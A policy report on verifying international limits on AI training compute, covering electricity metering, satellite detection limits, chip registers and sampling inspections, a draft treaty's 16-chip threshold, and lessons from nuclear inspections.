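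BC Hydro, the electricity company of British Columbia, Canada, has used this kind of subtraction to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. It compared readings from about 9,000 devices and cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. This is good evidence that a utility can find loads of that size, but BC Hydro was looking for missing electricity, and the operator of a cluster may pay its bills.

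Parshall also cites work by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who found that the pattern of a facility's power draw over time can distinguish training from inference. If that holds across many sites, metering could show whether a facility is training models or running inference, which chip counts and satellite images cannot show.

Electricity meters clearly reveal a cluster only if the operator has not tried to hide the load. Parshall calculates how many random site inspections it would take to find hidden clusters. If a developer spread a run of 10²⁶ operations over about 130 clusters of 16 chips, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within two years. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 such clusters, so the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year. Both figures assume that inspectors find any cluster at a site they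 visit.

All of these methods depend on electricity data that the inspector can trust. A government could order utilities in its own country to share their records, subject to privacy law, but it would need another government's help to get records from abroad. A satellite can photograph a site without anyone's permission.

### What a barely visible cluster could train

The 10-megawatt limit would matter little if smaller clusters could not train anything important. But 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation perform

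10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

At that rate they would reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most capable models, in about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶, California's threshold, would take just under ten months. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which could halve both times.

Smaller clusters are much less worrying by this measure. A thousand H100s would need almost ten months for 10²⁵ operations and eight years for 10²⁶, by which time better chips would be available. A hundred would need eight years for 10²⁵. Satellite images therefore start to become unreliable for finding clusters at about the size where a single cluster can still pass the legal thresholds within a year. Clusters of that size will matter more as training becomes more efficient, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first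 part of treaty enforcement to fail.

The satellite limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The upper figure is about the number of H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order.

Intelligence agencies may do better than these public studies suggest, because they can combine satellite images with informants and intercepted communications, and may have sensors that open researchers lack. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the true lower limit depends on what agencies can achieve with all of these, which is hard to estimate from public information.

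## Chip registers in proposed international agreements

Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a chip register, a central list of AI chips with their owners and locations. A register would also cover chips at small sites, which outside searches for large buildings can miss. Inspectors could check its entries by visiting the listed addresses, but finding unregistered chips is much harder. The lower a treaty sets its limits, the fewer unregistered chips it takes to break them.

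### From the factory to the scrapyard

A register would follow each chip through its working life:

1. The maker gives the chip a unique number. Everyone who handles the silicon on its way to becoming a finished chip signs for it, so if any goes missing, the last holder has to answer for it.
2. When the chip reaches its buyer, the registrar records the owner and location next to the number.
3. The owner reports every later sale or move.
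4. Owners of chips made before the register began declare what they have.
5. Inspectors pick chips at random from the list and check that each one is where it should be.
6. A broken or obsolete chip stays on the list until an inspector certifies its destruction. Otherwise an owner could explain any missing chip as scrap.

The chip's number also has to be hard to copy. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheater, and suggests a secret key or a physical trait that nobody can reproduce. The replica servers in the Supermicro case are a good reason to take this warning seriously.

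### A sample from ten million chips

Much of this process comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), where it is part of a larger system for checking what chips have trained. (Chinchilla was a language model.) In that system, a chip's built-in software occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory. The developer keeps records of its training runs and must show which run produced each fingerprint. The register lists which chips exist, so inspectors can draw a random sample and read the fingerprints.

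Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a developer carries out a run of about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, in a world with 10 million chips like the H100:

- At full speed, the run occupies about 3,800 chips.
- Each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the 3,800 hold at least one by the end. That is one chip in every 2,750 worldwide.
- For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors have to examine

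ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 1/2,750) ≈ 6,300 chips a month,

or about 77,000 a year.

Shavit also allowed for chips three times as fast, which raises the number of chips to check to 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The world's stock of advanced chips has since grown to about the size Shavit imagined, which was ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100e. Epoch AI thought the stock might reach 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the stock, so the same check would then need roughly 310 to 460 inspectors, which is still a small agency. Catching training runs the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, would take more than 30 times as many inspectors.

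Inspectors can sample only chips on the register, so they would never pick an unregistered one. Shavit acknowledges that governments might be unable to find many of the chips sold by 2023, and that these missing chips limit how small a training run the system could reliably catch. By the end of 2025, chips totaling about 20 million H100e had been sold without such a register.

### A register within a year, and six layers of checks

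Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a register as "high", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think governments could have one in less than a year. They assume as much political will as the United States had after the attacks of September 2001, and they have little confidence in most of their ratings. The "high" rating is believable for the database itself, which is ordinary software. Filling it would take longer, because millions of AI chips are already in use and Scher and Thiergart know of no central effort to track them.

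Scher and Thiergart also suggest a list of data centres that use more than about 1 megawatt, the power of roughly 1,000 H100s. The list might include sites with no AI chips, since an owner could install some later. Inspectors could compare the electricity that a site uses with what its listed chips should need, though a mixture of old and new chips would make this difficult. There may be tens of thousands of such sites, compared with just over 700 declared nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on the list of chips, because a few factories are easier to watch than thousands of buildings.

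A register would show who has the chips but not what they do with them. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of verification for rules about AI development:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | A rival state may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
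| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, and trusted computers re-run samples of it | Someone has to build the trusted computers and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
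| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and computer intrusions | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The first three still need years of research and testing. Taps and sensors also record only what happens where they are installed. For the next few years, the search for unregistered chips would therefore depend heavily on people who know about them and are willing to talk.

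### A draft treaty that starts at 16 chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute believes that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), already used principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

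Under the 2025 text, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Any cluster with more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed that limit, as would a single server with eight Blackwells (about 20 H100e). The owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger monitored data centres, but could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely.

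Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because training anything large on so few takes a long time. At 8 bits and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years for 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many, since 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025.

Each country would have 120 days to find all its clusters above the limit and submit a register of their chips, including each chip's type, location and serial number, and the links between chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips, even within one country, would require approval and 14 days' notice.

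The 120-day deadline doesn't fit the timetable in the paper's appendix, where Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest. A government that submitted its register on time would therefore probably omit many of its smallest clusters, and other countries could not tell whether it was slow or dishonest.

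The draft also lets owners keep chips off the register if they have no more than 16 H100e together. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain. The exemption spares small owners a lot of paperwork, but it makes the accounts harder to check. If factories had made 50,000 more chips than the register and the destruction certificates showed, the missing chips could belong to thousands of lawful small owners or be in one secret data centre.

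### Why the limits would have to fall

A limit of 16 H100e may not stay low enough for long. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall below two H100e after two years, and below one after three, to keep covering the same abilities.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes frontier training more efficient. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on hardware can't last without such restrictions. If they are right, a treaty that relied only on a chip register would get weaker every year, even if every entry were correct.

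Distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model, also makes smaller sites matter. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s and uses 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 per cent, a government could afford it. A register handles this better than satellites do, because it counts chips wherever they are. But by the draft treaty's figures, ten exempt clusters of 16 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks if they worked together without losing speed. Under the draft they would count as one cluster, but somebody would have to notice that they were connected.

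The limits could fall more slowly if governments cared only about the most capable models at any given time. Better algorithms help everyone, so whoever has the most chips will probably still train the best models. This reasoning doesn't apply if governments are worried about a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the compute needed for that keeps falling regardless of what the leading developers do.

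### Three tasks, and which one fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing such a treaty into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored facilities, finding existing chips outside them, and preventing misuse of the monitored chips. They argue that finding existing chips will fail first as the limits fall.

They argue that the other two tasks have a fallback. If governments lose track of new chips, they can stop production at the few factories that make them. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power. Neither works on a chip whose location is unknown. Lower limits also make tracking and monitoring more expensive but not impossible, whereas the smaller a hidden site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking works, the search has to succeed only once, when the treaty begins.

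That ordering depends on Scher and colleagues considering only specialised AI chips and excluding consumer graphics cards, although they expect a given amount of compute to become easier to run on consumer hardware. If gaming cards became good enough for training that breaks the treaty, governments would have to track millions of new ones into people's homes. Tracking new chips could then fail at the same time as finding old ones. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

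Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that they don't model how rivals such as the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This is a larger gap, because both fallbacks need the host government's cooperation. A foreign inspector can't shut down a Chinese factory or an American data centre if its government refuses.

Factory records would also be harder to trust, because some chips on every wafer are defective and outsiders may not know exactly how many. Suppose Huawei declared that it had made 880,000 H100e in a year, the output Epoch AI forecasts for 2026, and that 60 per cent of its chips worked. If 65 per cent actually worked, the factories would have made about 73,000 H100e more than the register listed. An inspector would notice only by counting the working chips at the end of the production line.

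Among private owners, finding existing chips probably would fail first. Between rival states, tracking new ones could fail just as early.

### What one per cent of the stock could train

With a world stock of 20 million H100e, a register that is 99 per cent complete omits 200,000 H100e. How much that matters depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit that nobody may exceed. Scher et al. set it at 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah et al. at 10²⁵, and both Aguirre and Miotti et al. at 10²⁷. The table assumes 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation.

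| Limit on a training run | Time 200,000 H100e would need | H100e that would reach it in a year | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3.5 hours | 80 | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 35 hours | 800 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 146 days | 80,000 | 0.4% |

A register that misses 1 per cent of chips is too inaccurate for even the most permissive limit, if all the missing chips are in one place. For the strictest limit, it could miss no more than four chips in every million. At the faster rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the times and chip numbers would be divided by two and a half.

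Today's public estimates are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's mistake over Oracle's chips changed the world total by about 5 per cent, and its range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide. A register could be much more accurate because it would list individual chips instead of dividing revenue by an assumed price. If 200,000 chips were missing, investigators would have their serial numbers and the name of whoever last signed for them. This works for chips registered at the factory, but for those already sold, investigators would have to reconstruct the list from old sales records. Some of the resellers have probably closed or have reason to lie.

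Old chips would still need monitoring even though new ones will soon outnumber them because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A developer could train the same model on 80,000 hidden H100e whether the world had 20 million or 200 million. The danger from old chips does eventually shrink, because AI chips typically last only a few years.

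### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts like these for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how countries without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors then count items, weigh containers, and take samples. They also use seals and cameras to avoid remeasuring everything at each visit.

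Nuclear material is easier to find than chips because it is rare, emits radiation, and leaves particles that inspectors can wipe from a surface and identify later. A chip that has left a building leaves no such trace. Chips are easier to account for in one way, since each is a separate object that can carry its own number, while inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium. Counting chips is also the part of AI verification that most resembles arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on measurements that experts can check independently, and that nothing similar yet exists for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm.

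The IAEA's early system focused on declared facilities and, according to Baker, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors much wider powers, including visits to almost any location in countries that agreed. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system, though it has faced few known attempts at serious cheating.

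A chip register without a right to search unlisted sites would have the same weakness as the early IAEA system. The draft treaty allows such searches, called challenge inspections, but only if the council led by the United States and China approves them by consensus. Either country could therefore block a search of its own territory. Under the draft, both could still use their own intelligence agencies, which might find a secret site but could not send an inspector inside.

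Even false declarations are useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Similarly, if a company declared 3,000 chips at one address, inspectors could compare that claim with its electricity bills and its suppliers' records.

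### Secrecy, sovereignty and power

A register would contain the address of every large AI data centre, which companies and armed forces may want to keep secret. Baker replies that governments have disclosed more sensitive locations before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Shavit suggests removing any storage that holds sensitive data and then taking the chips to a neutral site for inspection, so that inspectors need not enter the data centre.

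These replies address the risk of espionage better than the risk of attack. One advantage of concentrating chips, according to Scher and colleagues, is that they are easier to disable if a country breaks the treaty. A government that fears attack would see the register as a list of targets and have a reason to leave some chips out.

Smaller countries have a different complaint, which is that the terms are unequal. Only the United States and China would start with seats on the council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Countries that stayed out would find it very hard to buy AI chips, and one that left would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters. Scher and colleagues say that the council could expand and that access to chips would be a reason to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for unequal terms, since it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons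 while almost all the others promised never to build any. But most of those others had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas many countries already have AI chips.

The system could also give too much power to whoever ran it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips and monitored research, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superhuman AI. This argument will persuade only people who expect such AI soon. Baker and colleagues offer more practical safeguards, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and limiting verification to projects that use thousands of chips. The second safeguard conflicts with a limit of 16, which would bring many universities and small companies into the register.

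### Interest from governments and AI companies

None of the laws and export rules described in earlier sections creates a chip register. In the United States, the cluster reports under the revoked 2023 executive order came closest to one. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. As first steps, they suggested voluntary disclosures about data centres and a hotline between American and Chinese officials.

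In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A chip register could be one such tool if governments chose to set the pace by limiting compute.

Baker's history suggests that countries could begin with something much weaker than the draft treaty. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Under the November 2026 export rule, BIS already receives licence applications or reports for new AI chips going to five countries. To turn those files into a small register, BIS would have to record each chip's number and require owners to report later sales and moves.
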